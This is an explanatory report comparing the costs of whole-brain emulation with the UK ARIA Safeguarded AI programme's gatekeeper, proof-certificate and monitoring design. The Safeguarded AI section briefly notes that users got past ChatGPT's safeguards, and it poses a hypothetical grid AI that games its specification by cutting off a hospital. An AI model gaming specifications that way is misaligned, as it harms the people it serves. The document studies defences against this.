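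Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without saying how it was measured. The 2024 model scored 91% on its 164 predictions. If the figure came from there, it describes a brain model without a body and does not measure how closely the virtual fly's behaviour resembles a real fly's. Announcement text on Human Progress says the earlier model was 95% accurate at predicting motor behaviour, which matches its score on the 106 cell types. Eon's technical account gives no accuracy figure for the embodied fly.

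Neuroscientists reacted badly, including some close to the company. Kenneth Hayworth, who runs the Brain Preservation Foundation and has advised Eon privately, said he had warned it not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge, in an article that TechYes reproduced, that Eon was "not even close" to capturing a whole fly brain. He complained that the model lacked neurotransmitters and connection strengths, which is a little unfair because the model includes estimates of both. However, counting the synapses between two neurons doesn't measure how strongly one drives the other.

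Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope answers that, by that standard, Shiu's model would have been a partial upload before Eon used it, and so would any model that uses data on how neurons connect. This seems right. Eon connected existing models of a brain and a body, which is useful engineering but much less than the word "upload" suggests.

Eon is now raising money to work on mice and eventually humans, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), which gives no amount. Neither Andregg's announcement nor the technical account discloses any funding, so the emulation total in this comparison includes nothing for Eon.

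Researchers have now mapped some of the anatomy missing from Eon's fly. Janelia, an American research institute, has released a map of over 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with help from Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A separate map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, covers the fly's entire nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes findings from this second map, which suggest that local circuits throughout the body share control of behaviour. If so, a brain model that sends a few commands to a ready-made body leaves out part of the control system.

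The male map also led to many videos in which virtual flies played computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code and found that most of the videos didn't demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of one admitted that its virtual fly had overtrained on a single music track and couldn't play others.

### The roundworm objection

Critics of emulation often bring up the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists mapped its 302 neurons in 1986, and there is still no convincing digital worm. OpenWorm, a project from the 2010s, combined the wiring with models of the body and of the channels that carry currents in and out of neurons. A newer Chinese model, BAAIWorm, can move towards simulated chemicals. Schons calls these models' behaviour limited and often inaccurate, though he thinks they achieved a lot with little money.

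He replies to the critics that the worm is unusually hard to record. Researchers can record half its neurons only if they hold it still, and less than a third when it crawls. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that current software can't follow. Modellers have had the wiring for 40 years, but they still lack the activity data they need to tune their simulated neurons.

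This explains some of the failure, but if a shortage of recordings held back worm emulation, it will probably hold back fly emulation more. The best recordings in which individual fly neurons can be told apart cover about 1,500 of them, or 1% of the brain. The 2024 model avoided the shortage by predicting simple responses over one second. Getting a worm model to crawl, steer and find food is much harder, so the fly model's success doesn't show that flies are easier to emulate.

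Shiu and colleagues also point to studies in which the worm's wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spread between its neurons, partly because they signal to each other outside their synapses as well. The worm is therefore good evidence that a connectome isn't enough for an emulation, but weaker evidence that emulation would fail even with better data, because nobody has yet had that data for any animal.

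### One zebrafish, and what $100 million might buy

Larval zebrafish offer the best chance of getting it. They have about 100,000 neurons, and their transparent bodies let microscopes record most of them if researchers hold the larva still. The microscopes measure each neuron only about once a second, so the recordings blur together spikes that a neuron fires in quick succession.

Harvard, Janelia and Google have been using these advantages to collect activity and wiring from the same fish. After hundreds of attempts, they recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva during behavioural tasks, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. In March 2025 they released ZAPBench, a public benchmark in which programs use part of the recording to predict what the neurons do next. Proofreading was still under way when Schons wrote about the project, and he expected the full connectome in 2026.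 Modellers can then use the connectome and the recording to test whether a brain's wiring predicts its own activity. Shiu and colleagues had to compare FlyWire's map of one fly with experiments on others.

The zebrafish data have cost more than $10 million since 2019, or roughly $1.5 million a year. Schons estimates that about $100 million could pay for a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years. The money would go towards a production line for recording and mapping the whole brains of adult insects or young fish. At the price of the first zebrafish dataset, $100 million would buy fewer than ten, but he expects later ones to be much cheaper. Researchers could then test which biological details improve an emulation and study how connections change with experience.

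Computers would need very little of the budget, since a gaming PC can already run a simple model of a fly's brain. The expensive part is finding the right values for a model's adjustable numbers. The 2024 model had only one such number, but a detailed model of a single neuron can easily have 50,000, which would make 7 billion for a fly's whole brain.

Schons bases the estimate on conversations with dozens of experts and on guesses from technological trends, and he doesn't itemize it. The field is small, and the forecast isn't independent of the people it would benefit. Shiu built the fly model, co-wrote the 2025 report that Schons led, and works at Eon. The estimate is reasonable as a budget for collecting data, because the zebrafish project provides a known cost to start from. It is much less reliable as the cost of a finished emulation, because nobody knows how much data the update rules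 will require.

It also depends on what "well-validated" means. In one test that Schons describes, people try to tell a virtual animal from a recording of a real one. Eon's fly shows this test's weakness, because a body with good enough controllers might pass it with hardly any brain. The Carboncopies Foundation's standard of matching the activity inside the brain is harder to fake, and joint recordings and wiring maps make it possible to apply that standard.

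Preserving Hope is less optimistic, and imagines the first true upload of a fly taking billions of dollars and thousands of careers. The estimates differ partly because Preserving Hope means a copy of one particular fly that continues where the original left off, while Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals and to reproduce no individual's memories. His cheaper goal would still be expensive for this field, since $100 million over three to eight years is $12.5–33 million a year, about what the 2026 memo guesses the whole field spends now.

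## Emulating a human brain: what it might cost

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse brain, and about 2,400 times the volume. Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic, and they assume that researchers have already emulated a brain of fewer than a million neurons.

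His error bars are wide and run only towards later dates and higher costs. He writes that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the work could take ten years longer for the mouse and 20 to 50 years longer for humans. At the upper end of these ranges, a human emulation would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and arrive in the 2090s.

Schons's human emulation would be generic, like the fly emulation he has in mind, and would not have any particular person's memories or personality. That weakens the safety argument, because Eth's plan relies on copying intelligent, carefully chosen people.

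Schons also multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000 to estimate that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, which is more than his figure for the whole emulation. The connectome figure is probably higher because it uses current prices for microscopes and storage, while the emulation figure is for a project some 20 years away. A $100 billion connectome would cost $1.16 per neuron, close to where the trend in cost per neuron would be in 2030. A $30 billion one would cost 35 cents per neuron.

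Zanichelli and colleagues put a human emulation in their top budget category, "$10B+". They imagine governments, philanthropists and companies pooling money for it in about a decade or more, as happened with the Human Genome Project. Neither they nor Schons breaks down the cost of a human emulation in these summaries, although the team has published an open cost calculator for such projects.

### Scanning the brain

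The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a more detailed breakdown. Its author, who posts on the discussion site LessWrong as djbinder, doubts that emulation research is a good use of AI safety money. The author worked with Opus 4.6, a version of Anthropic's language model Claude, and says that the ideas and most of the main text are human work but that Claude wrote most of the appendices. Much of the arithmetic is worth redoing because it is in those appendices.

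A human brain occupies about 1,200 cubic centimetres. Dividing that into cubes 10 nanometres on a side gives 1.2 × 10²¹ cubes. The best multi-beam electron microscopes image 100–200 million cubes a second. At the higher speed, the calculation is:

- 1.2 × 10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10⁸ per second) = 6 × 10¹² seconds, or about 190,000 years

One microscope would therefore need 190,000 years, and 38,000 microscopes would need five. At the lower speed, both numbers of microscope-years double.

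The memo prices each microscope at $0.5–10 million, plus about as much again for maintenance over a working life of three to five years. A $1 million microscope that lasts four years therefore costs $0.5 million a year including maintenance, and 190,000 microscope-years cost $95 billion, roughly the memo's figure of $100 billion.

But $1 million per microscope is near the bottom of the price range, and at $10 million each the total would be $950 billion. Wellcome's mouse plan allowed $200–300 million for 100 microscope-years, or $2–3 million per microscope-year. At that rate, imaging a human brain would cost $380–570 billion. Buying tens of thousands of microscopes should lower the price of each, so $100 billion is possible, but it is a low estimate for electron microscopy.

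At the speed of the LICONN test, imaging a human brain with expansion microscopy would take about 900,000 microscope-years, nearly five times as many as with electron microscopes. The saving depends on combining LICONN's tissue preparation with optics as fast as ExA-SPIM's, which capture 56 times as many points per second. Nobody has yet built this combination, but it would reduce the work to about 16,000 microscope-years. At $250,000 each, the 16,000 microscopes needed to finish in a year would cost $4 billion.

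The memo also gives lower figures for the same scan. An appendix puts the total at $1–2 billion plus consumables, for which it gives no price. It allows only $0.8–1.6 billion for the microscopes, or $50,000–100,000 each, because it counts components instead of finished instruments. Elsewhere the memo gives about $1 billion for a scan spread over the equipment's lifetime, since 4,000 microscopes can do in four years what 16,000 do in one. These figures are compatible because they assume different microscope prices and scan times. Buying finished microscopes at ExA-SPIM's price and completing the scan within a year would cost $4 billion.

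One imaging pass can show four to six kinds of protein, and repeated staining can raise that to about 20. Each round requires imaging the brain again, so four rounds would increase the cost from $4 billion to $16 billion. Schons warns that modellers might need hundreds of molecular labels, far more than this method can provide.

The appendix also contains two plain mistakes. A block of tissue 1 millimetre on a side that expands 16-fold becomes 16 millimetres on a side, with a volume of about 4 millilitres. The appendix gives 16 centimetres and 4 litres, making the volume a thousand times too large, and so allows 10–20 rooms for gel that would fit in a few buckets. It also allows 6.5 hours to image each block, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of a block, and even the faster microscope would need nearly five days. Neither mistake affects the number of microscopes, which follows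 from the brain's volume and the imaging speed, but they are a good reason to check any figure that appears only in the appendices.

### From images to a connectome

The $4 billion pays for images, but people or software would still have to trace the neurons in them. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting errors in the software's tracing. At that rate, correcting the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years. Most neurons extend well beyond a cubic millimetre, so complete ones would take longer.

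With PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving, proofreading would still take 1.9 million person-years. That would cost about $40 billion at $22,000 per person-year, the low wage that fits Wellcome's budget. An estimate based on PATHFINDER's speed per cubic micron is higher, at 8.9 million person-years, or about $200 billion at the same wage. Proofreading would therefore cost between 10 and 50 times as much as the optimised scan unless software becomes able to do it with almost no human help.

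An error rate that is tolerable for a mouse brain would still be very expensive for a human brain, because over a thousand times as many neurons would need correcting. The memo's author expects the cost to disappear once AI can do most intellectual work. Schons expects that to happen within years and says many experts agree with him.

Storage is a smaller but still significant cost. The raw images would take up about 10²¹ bytes. Compressing them 100-fold would leave 10 exabytes, which would cost $2.4 billion a year to keep in the cloud or perhaps $100–500 million on purpose-built hardware. The finished wiring diagram would need only about 2 petabytes, at 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, so a project that traced neurons as quickly as it imaged them could delete most of the image data as it went.

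### Measuring how the brain changes

A project would have to measure the update rules separately. But microscopes sharp enough to show a synapse's molecular state destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them on the same synapse before and after an animal learns.

The memo proposes growing human neurons in the laboratory. Technicians would turn stem cells into neurons of a known type in plates with 384 small wells, and wait one to three months for them to mature. They would then stimulate the cells in a particular way, wait for a set time, preserve them chemically and use a microscope to see how their molecules had changed. Each well gives one measurement of the state that a neuron of a given type and starting state reaches after a given input. Measuring the change after both a minute and an hour would take two wells.

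A microscope could read about 17,000 wells a year, so a million measurements would need about 60 microscopes and five automated culture systems. The equipment would cost $20–40 million and the consumables another $50 million, for a total of about $100 million. A hundred million measurements would need 6,000 microscopes and cost $5–10 billion.

Nobody knows which number is closer. A million measurements might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own fixed rules, which researchers could study one type at a time. If the rules depend on which other neurons are nearby and what they are doing, a hundred million might be too few. According to the appendix, with ten million measurements this programme would cost about as much as the brain scan. Ten million measurements would cost $0.5–1 billion, which is close to the cost of a $1 billion scan but far less than the $4 billion scan the appendix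 mentions.

The memo's author also accepts a more basic objection, that neurons in a dish may not change in the same way as neurons in a brain. More measurements wouldn't fix that. A simulation of the molecules inside each synapse could cover more natural conditions and show every step of a change, not just the end. But at $20,000 to $2 million per simulated measurement, a million would cost $20 billion to $2 trillion. Even if each simulation replaced 10 to 100 experiments, as the author suggests, simulating would usually cost more than experimenting with current methods.

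Working out the update rules would mostly be a one-off cost. If people differ mainly in their wiring, a second emulation could reuse the rules from the first, and the only new cost would be a scan. But people's genes also affect how their neurons learn, so an accurate copy of a particular person might need some new experiments.

### Running the result

The memo's central estimate is that running an emulation would take 20,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI data centres, with a range of 10,000–40,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost $40,000 an hour (range $20,000–80,000), or about $350 million for a year of continuous use. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so even an emulation that thought five times as fast as a person would cost 40 times as much for the same work.

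Memory determines the number of chips. The simplest program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second, although neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it would reduce the computation 10- to 50-fold. The chips would still have to store the current state of every synapse, which takes about 3.5 petabytes if the emulation can learn. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that state would take about 44,000 of them.

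The central estimate is lower because it assumes modellers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves. Nobody has shown this in a detailed brain simulation, so the upper estimate of 40,000 chips has better support. Schons also gives 20,000 chips for a human brain, but that figure is for the simplest possible model neurons, so it doesn't confirm the memo's figure for much more detailed ones.

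In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China came closer than anyone else has to running a program this size, simulating 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. Schons explains that the processors spent much of that time waiting for signals from one another. The memo's author expects a human emulation to run at up to five times real speed, which is 600 times the speed of the Fudan simulation. The evidence for the faster method comes from networks small enough to fit on one chip, where there is no delay from signals between processors. If 20,000 H100s ran the emulation at 1/120 of real speed, each hour of brain activity would cost $4.8 million.

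The Fudan simulation had as many neurons as a human brain but did not reproduce the brain's wiring. The team extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also included only 47.8 trillion synapses. Schons thinks real neurons have five to ten times as many, which would mean 260–520 trillion in a brain, well above the memo's 170 trillion. If he is right, the memory requirement and running cost would rise.

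The model reproduced the blood-oxygen signals of a resting human brain quite well, and it could respond to images. But a program can match such signals without the right connections, so this is weak evidence that the model works as a brain does. The work mainly showed that a computer can simulate 86 billion simple neurons, though slowly.

### Adding up the parts

The table below excludes running costs. The favourable case assumes optimised expansion microscopy, storage on purpose-built hardware, software that proofreads without human help, and simple update rules. The unfavourable case assumes electron microscopes, cloud storage, proofreading at PATHFINDER's speed, and a hundred million measurements.

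| One-off cost | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | $4 billion | $100 billion |
| Storing the images for a year | $0.1–0.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Proofreading | Close to zero | $40–200 billion |
| Measuring update rules | $0.1 billion | $5–10 billion |
| Total | $4–5 billion | $150–310 billion |

Schons's estimate of tens of billions falls between the two totals, and his tenfold error bar covers most of the range. This support is only partly independent, because the memo draws mainly on the report he helped to write. The cost could also exceed the unfavourable case, since scanning alone would do so at Wellcome's microscope costs.

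Both totals leave out the fly and mouse emulations that would have to come first. They are also based on the first human scan succeeding. If modellers found afterwards that they had not stained an important protein, they would have to scan another brain. This is why the memo's author would want at least one complete mouse brain before anyone tried a human one.

The totals also exclude recordings of a living human brain. Measuring every neuron 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion data points a second. The best optical systems record about a million neurons 20 times a second in animals, or 20 million data points a second. Modellers would have to infer the activity from dead tissue. Schons suggests a series of studies, probably costing tens of millions of dollars, to find out what data this would require. Until someone does them, anyone pricing a human emulation has to assume that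 the inference is possible.

### What Europe's €607 million bought

The Human Brain Project is the closest thing to a historical test of large funding for emulation. Its founder, Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said it could reconstruct and simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the project expected €1 billion and received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. It therefore had about €61 million a year, compared with the €100 million a year implied by the original commitment.

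The project ran into trouble almost immediately. In 2014 Markram and the other two members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter complaining that the project was poorly managed and had partly lost its scientific direction. An independent committee recommended clearer goals, and in 2015 the project's board replaced the three executives with a larger group.

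The project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. Its researchers had made a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions and a model of part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons, about one 17,000th of the brain's total. They had also begun a trial with 356 epilepsy patients to test whether personalised brain models could help surgeons find where seizures start. Their work continues through EBRAINS, an online platform of data and simulation tools.

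The official evaluation was favourable. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a report for the European Commission, counted over 3,000 publications and 12 new companies. It found that the project had exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, especially those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes the panel's conclusion as "strongly positive".

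However, Pipa and colleagues describe the project's specific objective as building shared computing infrastructure for neuroscience, and they judge it mainly by that standard. The project became famous for Markram's promise of a simulated brain, but Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, told Scientific American that he saw only "bits of the brain". He and the panel can both be right, since the project could produce good tools without simulating a brain.

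This is weak evidence against spending tens of billions on emulation now. At the 2023 exchange rate, €607 million was about $670 million, less than Schons's estimate for a single mouse emulation. The money supported 155 institutions, in fields including robotics and medicine as well as brain simulation. When the project began, the only animals with complete connectomes were worms, so the modellers had little of the data they needed.

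The project is more useful as an example of how a large commitment can change after it is announced. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted that it would have won the money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". The project then distributed the money in four phases to laboratories that competed for grants and had their own research aims. Schons would put imaging, recording, animal housing and computing in one facility that worked only on emulation. That might prevent some of the fragmentation, but the facility's founders would have the same incentive to overpromise.

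### Stanford's digital brain

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which could easily be mistaken for another attempt at emulation. The project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are funding it, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford declined to disclose the amount.

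According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, remember things and describe what they experienced. The team will scan them with two machines in turn. A powerful MRI scanner will show changes in blood flow and oxygen to within about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors worn on the head will track brain activity millisecond by millisecond. The researchers will then train a large neural network to predict this activity and test it on situations it hasn't seen.

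A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells, and the scanner combines their effects into one reading. Suppose that volume holds 10,000 neurons. If each fires once a second, together they fire 10,000 times a second. If 100 of them fire 100 times a second and the others stay silent, the total is the same. The two cases might look almost identical on a scan, but a drug that silenced those 100 neurons would barely affect the first and stop all activity in the second. A network trained on the scans could predict both readings correctly without representing either circuit.

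The result would therefore be a simulation, not an emulation. The Stanford team hopes to go further, and proposes that a model which has to match behaviour as well as scans detailed in both space and time will predict brain activity at a higher resolution than either scanner can measure, comparable to that of electrodes inside the brain. Researchers could test this hypothesis against recordings from patients who already have electrodes for medical reasons. Even if it is correct, knowing how neurons fire wouldn't establish how they connect or how those connections change.

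"Digital twin" is also a loose description of Stanford's model. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick reserves the term for a model of one person that stays linked to their brain through new measurements, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, but Stanford will train its model on data from about 100 people. The project could be very useful for neuroscience and medicine, but it involves neither a connectome nor an emulation, so its funding wouldn't count towards the emulation total even if Stanford disclosed it.

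## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government funds work on verified AI through Safeguarded AI, ARIA's £59 million programme. It began in 2024 with a plan to let powerful AI run systems such as the electricity grid, but only after a computer had checked a proof that it would do so safely. ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million award that was central to the plan and dropped most of the work on physical systems. The programme now mainly funds tools for writing proofs, and proofs that software is secure.

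### The original design

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). He wanted to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and whatever it was controlling. Later that year he and 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described the wider family of such designs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

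- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The evidence can be a proof that the AI always meets it, or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. Testing can miss a lot. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

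Balancing an electricity grid was one of the programme's main examples. Operators have to match supply to demand continuously, which ARIA says cost Britain £7 billion in 2022/3. The example of an invented town shows how a gatekeeper could balance a grid.

Suppose an AI sets the output of the town's gas plant every half-hour. According to the world model, demand over the next half-hour will be between 90 and 110 megawatts, the wind farm will supply between 20 and 40, and a battery can supply or absorb up to 25. Writing *d* for demand, *w* for wind power and *g* for the gas plant's output, the specification requires the following for every *d* and *w* that the model allows:

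- −25 ≤ *d* − *w* − *g* ≤ 25

In other words, the battery must always be able to cover the gap.

The AI proposes running the gas plant at 70 megawatts and attaches a proof certificate, which is a record of its argument that a program can check. Demand minus wind is between 90 − 40 = 50 and 110 − 20 = 90, so the gap is at most 20. The checker repeats these subtractions and allows the action. If the AI proposes 60 megawatts to save fuel, the checker blocks it, because the gap would be 30 with demand at 110 and wind at 20. The AI can use that counterexample to make a better proposal.

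The town doesn't have to trust the AI that found the proof, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is very hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to do the checking. People still have to audit the world model and the specification.

Real wind and demand don't have such neat limits, so many guarantees would concern probabilities. Dalrymple gives an example of a specification that amounts to this:

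- P(the AI's control harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

One kind of certificate for such a limit works like a danger score. Mathematicians call it a supermartingale. It assigns a number to every possible state of the grid, and it has to meet four conditions:

- The score is never below 0.
- It is at least 1 in any state where harm occurs.
- It starts below 1/10,000.
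- From any harmless state, it doesn't rise on average at the next step.

The chance of harm must then be below 1/10,000. If it were 1/1,000, the score would reach 1 in one run in 1,000, so its average would have to rise to at least 1/1,000, which the last condition rules out. An AI can search for a suitable score by trial and error, while the checker only has to confirm the four conditions.

Dalrymple's example would allow a useless controller. If nobody balanced the grid there would be blackouts, so blackout victims would have suffered even if the AI had done nothing, and their suffering wouldn't count against the AI. The design therefore also needs a specification of what the AI has to achieve.

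Before switching the controller on, engineers could prove that it is safe in every situation the world model allows. Or they could check each action before the controller takes it, by proving that a simpler backup controller could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If that proof fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the proof from the previous step guarantees that it can make the grid safe. In either case, monitors would compare sensor readings with the world model and raise an alarm if they diverge.

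### Objections to the design

If a storm cuts the wind farm's output to 5 megawatts while demand is 110 megawatts, the gap is 35 megawatts and the town has a blackout, even though the proof was correct. A potential objection to the whole approach is that the world is too complex for anyone to model well enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model should include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that is provably safe over *n* steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of being safe in reality. The town's AI makes 17,520 decisions a year, so the guaranteed probability of a safe year is 98.3% if ε is one in a million, but only 17% if ε is one in 10,000. This is the right way to account for uncertainty, but no proof can establish ε, so engineers have to estimate it from the model's past failures, which are little help in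 predicting a kind of storm that has never happened.

People are even harder to model than the weather. The paper suggests listing everything they might do and making the proof cover every case, as the town's model does with demand. But allowing for too many possibilities can make the proof impossible. If demand could be anywhere from 70 to 130 megawatts and wind from 0 to 40, demand minus wind would range from 30 to 130. No setting of the gas plant would keep the gap within 25, so the checker would reject every proposal.

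Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. Their stronger argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts those assumptions in writing so that other people can examine them. That is a good reason to prefer explicit models, though the models could still be inaccurate.

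The town's specification also has a loophole. If the AI can disconnect customers, it can close the gap by cutting off the hospital, since that lowers demand. Engineers would soon notice this loophole, but open-ended tasks have many more. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rough substitute for "harm" might work well until an AI starts optimising for it, and then fail.

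They answer that most approaches to AI safety have to define what the AI should aim for, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. They expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict. Engineers can also sometimes specify a whole system when they can't specify its parts. For example, nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but engineers can require that a self-driving car not hit anyone.

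ARIA avoided the worst of this problem through its choice of applications. Dalrymple looked for areas that scientists already understood, could measure in detail and could predict in principle. Success with a power grid would therefore have been good evidence about similar engineering problems but weak evidence about chatbots.

Proofs can also take a lot of work. The town's proof needed only a few subtractions, but checking every combination of extremes for *n* uncertain quantities takes 2ⁿ checks. That is more than a billion for 30 quantities, and a neural network might still fail somewhere between the extremes. Even ordinary software is slow to verify. Nora Ammann, who now runs the programme, writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines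 per person-year.

Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would do this work. They suggested training a proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it wouldn't learn enough about the wider world to be dangerous. The evidence since then is encouraging for software. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and the tasks were ordinary programs. In the programme's revised thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann accepts that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. She puts more hope in certificates that an AI learns to construct, such as the danger score.

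Before ARIA cancelled anything, it had also relaxed its standard to allow less than a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 and says that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, but Dalrymple's updated version of the 2024 thesis accepted level 7. At that level, a program searches for dangerous cases and would find them all if it ran for ever, but when it stops, nobody can tell how many it has missed.

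### Where the £59 million was to go

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to address a common doubt about whether the idea could work. The first, scaffolding, would build the languages and software experts need to write world models, specifications and proofs, to show that they can specify safety for real systems. The second, machine learning, would train a controller that had provable safety limits and performed better than an ordinary one, at least in simulation. The third, applications, would get an organisation to use such a controller in its normal operations.

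The first £3.5 million was for theory. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, most of them at British universities, for an average of about £160,000 per project. Three Oxford projects received over £1 million between them, according to the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*. Many of the projects use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how parts combine into larger structures. They aim to produce a shared language for modelling very different systems, because those systems can affect each other. A lockdown, for example, changes the demand for electricity as well as the course of an epidemic. A project at Birmingham works on supermartingale certificates.

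Another £14.2 million was for software that stores models and checks proofs, and for interfaces that help people write and review them. ARIA expected to fund three to six teams for 27 to 30 months, with a decision after a year on whether to continue, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*.

One non-profit organisation was to receive all £18 million for the machine-learning area. Dalrymple wanted the work done in a secure facility under strict confidentiality, because a method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also help people who wanted to misuse AI.

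These three amounts total £35.7 million, leaving £23.3 million for everything else. Some of that remainder went to six teams that ARIA chose from law, economics and other social sciences. They study questions such as how to combine different people's views about acceptable risk, how to make AI follow the law, and how to verify a system without revealing private information.

Nine teams won first-phase grants to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. One of them, SAGEflex, is designing safety specifications and test problems for AI that would coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Researchers have studied this kind of AI for years, but grid operators haven't adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical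 supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA originally expected to fund two to four full teams after this phase.

### How the plan changed

ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for the £18 million award, but cancelled it in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said he had told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

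A few months later ARIA dropped the second phase of applications for physical systems such as grids and supply chains. The applications area would focus on cybersecurity instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first-phase projects will run to their planned end, and a few that have made exceptional progress may get extensions.

Dalrymple then moved to an advisory role and Ammann replaced him as director. Her appointment doesn't look like a victory for a rival view, since she had worked on the programme since before it began, co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and took part in the conversation that led to the first cancellation. ARIA says she had effectively been running the programme alongside Dalrymple.

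Ammann's revised thesis, published in May 2026, moves the £18 million to the first technical area, now called tooling, which is fully funded. The plan for this area is much broader than it was in 2024. Ammann wants software that lets large numbers of AI agents write proofs in parallel, with a shared database that accepts a theorem only if its proof passes the checker. Because the AI will produce far more than anyone can read, the tools should direct people to the specifications and assumptions that each guarantee depends on. The old machine-learning area no longer exists and applications is now TA2, so "TA2" refers to machine learning in documents from before the change and to applications in later ones.

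### ARIA's explanation

ARIA says it made these changes mainly because the pace of progress in frontier AI "exceeded our original projections". But the faster progress affected the parts of the plan in different ways.

The case for cancelling the £18 million award is that AI models were likely to gain many of the needed abilities without it. In 2024 Dalrymple thought ARIA would have to pay for fine-tuning, or extra training on specialised tasks, before AI models could write good world models and proofs. By November 2025 he expected many of these abilities to arrive "by default". Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and he cited measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Vilkinsons (2026) gives the same explanation in *Safeguarded AI*, though his company, HASH, receives money from the programme. METR's results mostly concern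 software, so they are good evidence that models would get better at writing code and probably proofs, but weaker evidence that a model could describe a power grid accurately.

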